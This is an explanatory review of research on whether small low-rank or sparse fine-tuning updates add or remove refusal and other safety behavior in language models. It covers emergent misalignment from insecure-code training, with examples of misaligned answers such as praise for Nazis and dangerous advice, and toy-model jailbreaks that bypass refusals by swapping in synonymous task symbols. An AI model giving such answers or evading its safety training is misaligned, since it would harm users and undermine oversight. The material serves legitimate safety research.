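# Low-rank and sparse fine-tuning updates that add or remove safety behavior in language models

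## What a fine-tuning update is and what its small size could mean

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies fine-tune models to follow instructions, to work in a specialty such as medicine or programming, and to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also remove that caution, sometimes by accident, and it can make a model behave badly on subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. When this happens, the change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is often small by some measure. In some experiments, nearly all of a model's billions of weights don't change at all. The small change might itself contain the new behavior, or it might only turn on something already spread through the rest of the model.

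### Weights, updates and two kinds of smallness

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Most of their computation consists of multiplying vectors by weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear projection and adds its result back through another, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. (This ignores a normalization step, most of which can be folded into the neighboring matrices.) Whatever a layer adds remains unless a later layer removes it, so a small early addition can reach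 every later layer. The stream has 5,120 dimensions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf (2026) studies in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. With so many dimensions, layers can keep different information in different subspaces, or sets of directions, without interference.

Take one weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning update is the difference:

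ΔW = W_after − W_before

Each weight matrix in the model has its own update, ΔW, of the same shape. In full fine-tuning, every entry of every ΔW may be nonzero.

An update is sparse if most of its entries are zero, so that training has changed only a small share of the individual weights. Rank is a different matter: it counts the independent directions a matrix uses. A rank-1 matrix is the product of one column b and one row a, and its effect on an input x is easy to write down:

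ΔW·x = b·(a·x)

The dot product of the row and the input gives a single number, and the matrix outputs the column multiplied by that number. The output of a rank-one update is therefore always a multiple of the same column, even though usually all of the update's entries are nonzero. An update can also be sparse without being low-rank. Changing every diagonal entry of a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix and nothing else alters only about 0.02% of the weights, but the update has full rank. "Small" can thus mean low-rank, sparse, or low in magnitude, which neither rank nor sparsity measures, so the word always needs a qualifier.

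Most of the experiments on small updates rely on a method that imposes low rank from the start. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained two thin matrices beside it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, so the product BA has rank at most r. B starts at zero, which leaves the model unchanged when training begins. Together, A and B form a LoRA adapter, which contains r(d + k) numbers. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, that is 10,240r numbers.

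| What training may change | Numbers trained | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 26,214,400 | 100% |
| Rank-32 adapter | 327,680 | 1.25% |
| Rank-1 adapter | 10,240 | 0.04% |

The method is popular because of these savings. By adapting two types of attention matrix at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Performance barely depended on rank in their tests. On WikiSQL, where the model turns plain-English questions into database queries, it scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

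A success of this kind shows that a low-rank solution exists, but not that unconstrained training would find one. To learn whether full fine-tuning does, one has to measure how much of ΔW its few strongest directions account for.

### Which behavior counts as safety behavior

The two safety behaviors at issue are refusing harmful requests and not giving misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A model can lose one and keep the other. A model that has lost its refusals will help a user who asks for something dangerous, but may still answer ordinary questions normally. A model that gives misaligned answers might suggest violence to someone who only asked how to make quick money.

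In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) distinguish weakened refusal from emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even with small amounts of data, and even when the data are benign. They reserve the term emergent misalignment for a broader failure, in which fine-tuning increases misaligned behavior and both the prompts and the bad content lie outside the training domain. This definition excludes a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice, as well as a model that gives wrong answers because training damaged its capabilities.

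### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which reuses the dataset, gives SQL injection and overly permissive file settings as examples and notes that no comment in the code acknowledges the flaw. Nothing in the training data states a harmful intent, yet the resulting model misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results.

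The original experiment had two controls. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other, educational-insecure, kept the insecure answers word for word but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control produced broad misalignment. The educational-insecure control is the most informative part of the design, because it trained the model to write the same flawed code as the original insecure dataset. Betley and colleagues attributed the difference to the educational framing, which explains the answers without assuming that their writer meant harm.

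How often the misbehavior appears depends heavily on the questions. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence. By this measure, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior", and suspect a selection effect. The rates also vary widely between models. Drake and Eberstadt give the original team's figures as about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In their own run of the Qwen recipe, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, and the confidence interval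 included the original 4.7%.

The effect is real but inconsistent across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then compared insecure-code training with secure-code training in twelve open models, using 240 prompts of their own. Only two of the twelve showed a significant difference under both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. This matters for research that examines the weights, which mostly uses much smaller models. Nadaf takes the main measurements from 14-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. Models like these, which researchers deliberately train to show a flaw so that they can study it, are called model organisms.

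Models trained on the educational control data can also be more misaligned than they first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when they added a note about preparing class materials to the same questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%. In Nadaf's smaller model, the educational versions were no less misaligned than the insecure-code versions, giving misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time compared with 1.8% to 5.2%. Fine-tuning can evidently leave a behavior in place that the standard questions don't elicit, and any claim to have removed the behavior has to account for that.

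### Compact disposition or compact switch

If a small update produces broad misbehavior, the compact disposition reading is that the update itself contains the mechanism that produces the misbehavior. The compact switch reading is that the update only turns on or off mechanisms spread through the rest of the model.

A toy model shows why the size of the update can't settle this. Let y be the part of a model's output that concerns us, and let

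y = g(x)·F(x)

Here F contains nearly all the model's parameters and computes a malicious answer to any question x. The gate g is a single number c, the same for every question. In the starting model c = 0, so F has no effect on the output. Fine-tuning then changes c to 1. This update has rank 1 and only one nonzero entry, so it is as sparse as an update can be, yet it changes the model's behavior on every question. Someone who examined only ΔW would see the change in c but learn nothing about what F does.

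By contrast, suppose y = F(x) + s(x), where F is now an ordinary, harmless model and s is a small new function that adds the same rude remark to every answer. This update is also small, but here it is small because the new behavior is simple, and s contains all of that behavior.

The size of ΔW measures the distance from the starting model. It does not measure the complexity of the behavior at the other end. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the distinction exact. They define the complexity of a task T, written C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score when it also has access to a model's weights θ. The difference,

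C(T) − C(T | θ)

is the information about the task that the model already held. A working adapter is one such program, so its length puts an upper limit on C(T | θ). It puts none on C(T).

Their measurements support this for ordinary skills, though they did not test safety behavior. Programs as short as 151 kilobytes brought models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some of the three tasks tested: mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. The program length needed for a given task depended on the starting model. Reaching the best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes from a model fresh out of pretraining. It took several orders of magnitude less to reach the same performance from a version of that model after post-training (the fine-tuning a developer does before release).

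However, this doesn't settle the question in favor of the compact switch reading. Any behavior that consists of fluent English has a high C(T), because a program without a model would have to produce the English too. Both readings grant that the starting model, rather than the update's 10,240 numbers, supplies the knowledge of chemistry or history that a harmful answer draws on. They disagree about whether the update created the inclination to use that knowledge harmfully or only activated an organized way of behaving badly that the starting model already had.

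Some general evidence suggests that a small update can work by strengthening features already in the model. Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 update to GPT-3 with the matrix it modified in one middle layer. The original matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the update's directions, compared with 21.67 along its own strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The update's own strength was 6.91, about 21.5 times the original matrix's strength along the same directions. They concluded that the update amplifies features the model had learned but not emphasized. They also cautioned against expecting a small rank to work for every task, giving the example of a task in a language other than the one used in pretraining. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites later studies with similar findings, in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit, acted as a thin wrapper around existing abilities,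 or bypassed an ability and left it intact.

Of these general tests, the one in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) is the closest to misalignment. A transformer stores vectors for each token it processes and uses them to produce later tokens. Loos and Eberle took the vectors stored by a fine-tuned model and had the original model generate text using them. When they tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, the original model never did, and the original model using the fine-tuned model's vectors did so 4.8% of the time. New skills, such as extracting structured records from text, mostly failed to transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning may work here like learned steering, activating behavior the original model can already express.

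This fits the idea that the update acts as a switch fairly well, but doesn't prove it. The altered weights computed those vectors, which may carry much more than a signal to turn the behavior on. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the behavior seemed to depend less on the stored vectors with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

A switch could also work in two ways. Drake and Eberstadt distinguish erosion, in which fine-tuning lets a model drift back toward its state before safety training, from amplification, in which fine-tuning strengthens one specific direction. A user could see the same answers in both cases.

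### What each reading predicts

Since size can't decide between the readings, the evidence has to come from interventions. There are four main kinds.

| Test | If the update is a compact disposition | If the update is a compact switch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the compact part after training | The behavior goes, and no change of prompt brings it back | The behavior may go on ordinary questions, but the machinery remains and something else can set it off |
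| Block the compact part during training | The model fails to acquire the behavior, or has to build it from scratch in other weights | Blocking the machinery prevents the behavior; blocking one route to the switch may achieve little, because training can find another |
| Look for the update's target before training | The starting model contains no ready-made target | The target is already there, and activating it makes the untouched model misbehave |
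| See whether the behavior grows back | Regrowth takes about as much bad data as the first time | Regrowth is quick and uses the same machinery |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Deleting all of ΔW restores the starting model on either reading, so only partial deletions are informative, and one that fails may have removed the wrong part of ΔW. Blocking, by contrast, can succeed for an uninformative reason, because a constraint that stops a model from learning anything also stops it from learning to misbehave. Experimenters therefore need to check that the model still learns the narrow task, and to block a random subspace of the same size for comparison.

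A switch would explain quick regrowth, but so would an incomplete deletion. Finding the target in advance is stronger evidence of a switch. Even so, if steering a model along a direction before fine-tuning makes it misbehave, this shows only that the model is capable of the behavior. Testing whether fine-tuning uses that direction requires blocking it during training and checking whether the misbehavior still appears.

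## How to measure whether an update is low-rank or sparse

Nearly every update from full fine-tuning has strictly full rank, because thousands of small training steps change the weights at least slightly in every direction. Researchers therefore use approximate measures of rank that discount the directions with little change, but these measures can give opposite results for the same matrix. Counting changed weights can also mislead, because the number format of the saved model can make a dense update look sparse.

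### Five measures of rank

All the rank measures start from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_N u_N v_Nᵀ

The u's are unit-length columns perpendicular to one another, and the vᵀ's are rows with the same properties. The singular values σ, sorted from largest to smallest, give the strength of each direction. N is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions and therefore its highest possible rank. Direction i has energy σᵢ², and its share of the total energy is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ². One of the measures instead uses each singular value's share of their sum, qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ.

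Take a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01·σ₁ | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² = 1/p₁ | 2.0 |

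The total energy is 100 + 99 = 199, so the strongest direction alone holds just over half of it. Reaching 90% takes that direction plus 80 of the weak ones. The entropy measure, which ranges from 1 when only one direction is active to 100 when all are equally strong, stays high because the strongest direction contributes only 10/109, or 9%, of the sum of the unsquared singular values. The participation ratio and the stable rank depend mostly on the largest singular values, so they come out near 4 and 2. Both "full rank" and "highly concentrated" are accurate descriptions of this matrix.

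### Comparing an update with noise

None of these numbers means much without its value for a matrix that has no structure. In an m × n matrix of independent random numbers with variance 1, the total energy is about mn and the largest singular value is about √m + √n. The stable rank is therefore close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square matrix this is a quarter of the maximum, so a random 100 × 100 matrix has a stable rank of about 25. The example's stable rank of 2.0 is far below that, but its threshold count of 100 is about what noise would give.

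*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) makes this comparison for all five measures. Altaf fine-tuned every weight in the attention and MLP matrices of two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 instructions with answers, and used the difference between two random initializations of the same model as noise. By the threshold count, the Qwen update reached 97.3% of the maximum rank and noise reached 99.6%, and Altaf at first concluded that fine-tuning makes a diffuse change. But the stable rank, computed from the same singular values, was 4.5 times lower for the update than for noise.

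A noise baseline is easy to exceed, so Altaf added controls unrelated to alignment: Wikipedia articles, Python code, and the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each one shuffled. These runs used the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens as the instruction run. Another pair of runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to one prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. One run used 10,000 real preference pairs. Its control used the same pairs but swapped the labels in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn.

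The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as fractions of the maximum rank and averaged over all attention and MLP matrices, were:

| Measure | Instructions | Wikipedia | Code | Scrambled text | DPO | DPO, half the labels swapped | Noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.941 | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.745 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.928 | 0.846 |
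| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.531 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.716 | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.202 | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.754 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.436 | 0.178 |
| Energy in top direction | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

The instruction update's measured rank is about 2% below that of noise on the threshold count, 12% on the entropy measure, 25% on the energy rank, 50% on the participation ratio and 78% on the stable rank. Counting only singular values above 0.1·σ₁ widens the gap on the threshold count from 2% to 18%. Altaf attributes the differences between measures to the update having a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones that together hold most of the energy.

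### Why the shape does not single out alignment training

The control updates, trained on Wikipedia and code, are also concentrated, so the concentration of the instruction update doesn't show that alignment is a small, targeted change. On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005, and every confidence interval for the differences includes zero. On SmolLM2, stable rank does depend on the data, but instruction tuning (0.025) falls between Wikipedia (0.020) and code (0.034).

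In the DPO control, the model trained on real labels favored the preferred answer on 65% of held-out pairs, and a second run with another seed reached 74%. The model trained with half the labels swapped was at chance, 51%. Yet the two kinds of update had nearly the same shape and size. Scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, gave the most concentrated update, with 21% of the energy in a single direction on SmolLM2. Altaf tested whether this happens because the update mostly pushes the model toward frequent words, but other runs showed the same pattern, so the result remains unexplained.

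What a model learned affects the directions of its update more than how unevenly the update is spread across them. When each update was flattened into a single vector, the two real-label DPO runs had a cosine similarity of 0.084, although they shared only 16% of their training pairs. The second real-label run and the swapped-label run shared just as many pairs, but their similarity was 0.001. This is a single comparison on one small model. None of the datasets targeted refusal, so Altaf's controls concern instruction following and general preferences, not safety training specifically. Still, before treating a concentrated safety update as evidence of a compact mechanism, researchers now need to show that ordinary training on harmless text doesn't produce the same concentration.

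The pattern also holds in thirteen pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. These include base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and versions specialized in code or mathematics. In every pair, the threshold count was between 91% and 99% of the maximum, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold count was 98.0% of the maximum and the stable rank was 0.082, compared with 0.373 for noise. Instruction-tuned models weren't consistently different here either. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a less concentrated update than the code model built on the same base, but at 1.5 billion parameters the instruction-tuned model had the more concentrated update.

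In one of these pairs, the obvious base model for the OLMo 2 instruction-tuned checkpoint turned out not to be its parent. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 and didn't share an initialization. But their difference had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the true update, so a rank measure alone would not have revealed the mistake.

### What an unchanged rank of the weights shows

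Some researchers measure the rank of the full matrix W before and after fine-tuning, instead of the rank of ΔW. Using this method, Taiqiang Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that post-training barely changes the entropy effective rank of W. They took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement and found that post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06% in Qwen3-8B.

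Adding an update ΔW to a weight matrix W shifts each singular value of W by at most the largest singular value of ΔW (Weyl's inequality). If the update is small compared with W, the large singular values therefore barely change, whatever the update does to the model's behavior.

To show how little this reveals about behavior, Altaf added random updates to the Qwen3-0.6B base model, each matching the size of the real post-training update in every matrix. The effective rank of W changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. Another random update had the same singular values as the real one but pointed in random directions, and the model scored 5.8% with it. The real update produces the instruction-tuned model, which scored 64.5%, so two updates with the same singular values can have very different effects on accuracy.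 Altaf notes that these results show only that the rank of W can't determine whether post-training is deep, not that it is deep.

Wu and colleagues also proposed an edit that keeps the strongest directions of ΔW, up to its effective rank, and shrinks the rest. Because the effective rank is so close to its noise value, the edit left 98.9% of the update's energy unchanged in Qwen3-0.6B, and it had no detectable effect on GSM8K. Multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Altaf found a change of less than one point there, with an uncertainty of about three points either way.

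### How many weights change

The best-known evidence for sparse updates comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. In reinforcement learning the model generates answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after this kind of training, and they counted DPO and similar preference methods as part of it. If θ⁰ and θ¹ are the full lists of n weights before and after, then

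sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that differ between θ⁰ and θ¹) / n

In the main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The sparse updates were nearly full-rank, with an average rank of 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum, because the changed weights were scattered across nearly every matrix.

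The most striking cases, in which training altered only about 5% of the weights, depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix repeats the count with stricter tolerances:

| Model | Training method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | KTO (preference training) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
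| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Under the strict tolerance, training changed 28% of the weights in Eurus-7B, not 4%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of each weight, which in effect checks whether the stored values are identical. On a newer set of models, they still found that reinforcement learning left far more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%).

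### How rounding makes an update look sparse

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighboring bf16 values near a weight w is roughly |w|/128, so a change smaller than about |w|/256 rounds back to the old value. For a weight near 0.02, the neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 60 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changed.

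If the only copy of the weights is in bf16, each of those small steps is lost and the next one starts again from the old value. Altaf's first runs worked this way, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit weights, at most 0.001% stayed unchanged. Judged by their bf16 weights alone, these ordinary fine-tuning runs would have looked as sparse as any of the reinforcement learning models.

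Most reinforcement learning systems instead keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps add up, and round it to bf16 whenever the model runs. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same from one step to the next.

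The changes that rounding hides can have a large effect on accuracy. In an experiment from *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one training step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the copy rounded to bf16 was still at 19% after three steps. The improvement was spread over changes too small to register in most of the bf16 weights.

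Direct tests also suggest that the sparsity comes from rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training in 32-bit precision and got models with identical performance and no sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that fewer steps would be lost to rounding, the sparsity largely disappeared.

Rounding is only part of the explanation. With a 32-bit master copy, a weight that drifts steadily will eventually cross a rounding boundary, yet more than a third of the weights were unchanged in a model trained for over 3,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning consistently changes certain parts of each matrix more than others, and that rounding hides the weaker changes. Five runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights more often than chance would predict. Some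 overlap is expected, because small weights have finer rounding steps and change more easily in any run. But when they scrambled the internal arrangement of two layers, the overlap fell to the chance level in those layers and stayed high in the others, so the starting model does influence which weights visibly change.

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained models while freezing every weight that had stayed the same in an earlier full run. The new models performed as well as those from the full run or better, and in the DPO experiment 94.0% of the weights matched between the two. Part of that match is automatic because the frozen weights hadn't changed in the full run either. The result shows that training can work without updating those weights, but identifying them took a complete training run.

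They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers to which the model already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the rounding explanation, since familiar answers require smaller changes. The result also suggests that supervised fine-tuning on bad answers from another source, the usual way to produce emergent misalignment, should give dense updates when all weights are trained.

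### A theory of sparsity in DPO

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for DPO's updates to be sparse. For each pair i, the margin mᵢ measures how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before training. DPO minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) over all pairs. Each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)), which starts at one half and shrinks toward zero as the model learns the pair.

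They then assume that the weights move so little that each margin changes linearly. Let Φᵢ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's, times a constant. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the total change in the weights is

Δθ = Σ AᵢΦᵢ

where Aᵢ adds up the pair's influence over the whole of training. If some update can satisfy all the preferences at once, the direction of Δθ approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only the hardest pairs determine this direction. With S such pairs, and at most s nonzero entries in each Φᵢ, the update has at most S·s nonzero entries.

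The argument depends on Φᵢ being sparse. Sasaki and Sato expect this because the two answers in a pair often share many words, and the gradients from those shared words cancel. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, more than 90% of the entries of Φᵢ were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for the corresponding gradient in supervised fine-tuning. Training also came to depend on fewer pairs. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top tenth of the pairs accounted for 12% of the total influence after one pass through the data and 52% after three.

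These measurements support both parts of the mechanism, but they don't show that the final update is sparse. About 7.5% of the entries of Φᵢ were not close to zero in the Llama model, so 14 hard pairs with different active entries could cover every weight. Entries close to zero can also still change their weights, and Altaf's DPO runs in 32-bit precision changed practically every weight. Adam further weakens the link between small gradients and small updates because it rescales each weight's gradient, so a weight with a tiny but steady gradient can move about as far as one with a large gradient.

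Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may fail in large models, and that the cancellation may vanish when two answers have little in common. The second limitation could be a particular problem for safety training, where a pair often consists of a refusal and a compliant answer that differ from the first word onward.

### Imposed rank and measured rank

The trainer chooses the rank of a LoRA adapter, so measuring that rank afterwards reveals nothing about the task. In full fine-tuning, the spectrum of ΔW results from training.

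The rank of a freely trained update and the rank an adapter needs to learn the same skill don't predict each other. Mukherjee and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues both found that free updates from reinforcement learning have close to full rank, yet Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and others in which even rank-1 adapters could match full-parameter reinforcement learning. The same skill can evidently have both a rank-1 solution and a full-rank one. Altaf cites a similar contrast from earlier work by Dan Biderman and colleagues, in which keeping 90% of the energy of a full fine-tuning update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. That result measures how much energy would be lost by cutting the finished update down to a low rank, not how well a low-rank adapter would do if trained from the start.

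A rank limit can also change what the model learns. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained 31-million-parameter transformers on artificial facts and then edited some of those facts by fine-tuning. Limiting the rank of the update made the edit more effective in some cases.

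## What safety training changes in the weights

The spectrum of an update depends little on what the model learned, so understanding what safety training does to a layer requires examining the update's directions. Each direction of ΔW pairs an input direction, which determines which inputs activate it, with an output direction, which determines what it adds to the layer's output. Four studies that first appeared in 2024 examined what safety training changes in weights, neurons or outputs. The models they tested are now old, and later work has confirmed some of the findings and revised others.

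### Directions that respond to unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language so they could control what counted as unsafe. Each prompt pairs a task with an object, and only the combination can be unsafe. For example, "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb", and asking for the history of bombs is also harmless. They taught these tasks to a six-layer transformer with about three million parameters. Safety training then taught it to output a fixed null symbol for unsafe combinations and to treat safe ones as before. They compared three methods: imitating the safe output, DPO, and unlearning, which imitates the safe output and also lowers the probability of the unsafe one.

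Their analysis concerns the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately, and specifically the first of its two matrices. Let W be this matrix before safety training. For an incoming activation a, the matrix afterwards gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀa)uᵢ

The number σᵢ(vᵢᵀa) measures how strongly direction i of the update responds to a. In the toy model's last layer, it was close to zero for safe prompts and much larger for unsafe ones, with the response concentrated in a few directions. Stronger safety training made the contrast sharper.

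The output directions uᵢ lay mostly in the left null space of W, which consists of the outputs that W cannot produce. Jain and colleagues describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space. The original term Wa remains, so the layer's output does not vanish. The update adds a component that W could not produce, which moves unsafe prompts into a region of their own. In the toy model's deeper layers, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters. Measured by the sum of singular values, the strongest direction of variation made up nearly 62% of the total for the unsafe cluster and 12% for the safe one.

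The null-space result, like rank, needs a baseline. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and a random direction would have about three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. A control model trained only on ordinary instructions provides a more informative comparison. Its update lay less in that space than the safety updates did.

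Jain and colleagues also tested ΔW by setting the weights to W + αΔW and raising α from 0 (the model before safety training) through 1 (the trained model) to 1.5. As α rose, the clusters moved steadily apart. For the imitation method, going past 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, with little loss of performance on safe prompts. DPO and unlearning did not show this gain. Because the test scales every direction of ΔW at once, it can't show that the few strong ones are enough. *LoX* (2025) extrapolates a low-rank version of the alignment update, on the hypothesis that later fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting the update's strongest directions.

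The jailbreaks show that the learned response was narrow. One kind replaced a task symbol with another that meant exactly the same thing but had not appeared in safety training. The DPO model then carried out the unsafe task with 96.1% accuracy. Across the successful jailbreaks, ΔW responded about as weakly as it did to safe prompts. The update had learned to detect inputs like those in its training data, but the model could still do the unsafe task.

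Evidence from real models is more limited, so the finding that ΔW responds mainly to unsafe inputs rests mostly on the toy model. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B also separated safe from unsafe prompts after fine-tuning, and the Llama-2 update lay largely in the left null space of the original weights. However, Meta had not released a version with instruction training alone, so ΔW for Llama is the chat model's weights minus the pretrained model's, which mixes the effects of learning to converse and learning to refuse.

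### How DPO bypassed toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language instead of refusal. Their model was GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They wrote the output of an MLP with n neurons as a sum:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m_n v_n, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ·x)

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which it compares with the residual stream x, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the stream. The activation mᵢ sets how much of vᵢ the neuron adds, and f is a fixed nonlinear function.

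To find the neurons that promote toxic text, a linear classifier was trained on 561,808 online comments. The classifier gives a direction in the residual stream that separates toxic from harmless comments, and the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with it were selected. Many of these vectors raise the probability of insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

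DPO with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. A cosine of 0.99 alone would allow a perpendicular change of about 14% of a vector's length, but the average difference in norm was also below 0.00001.

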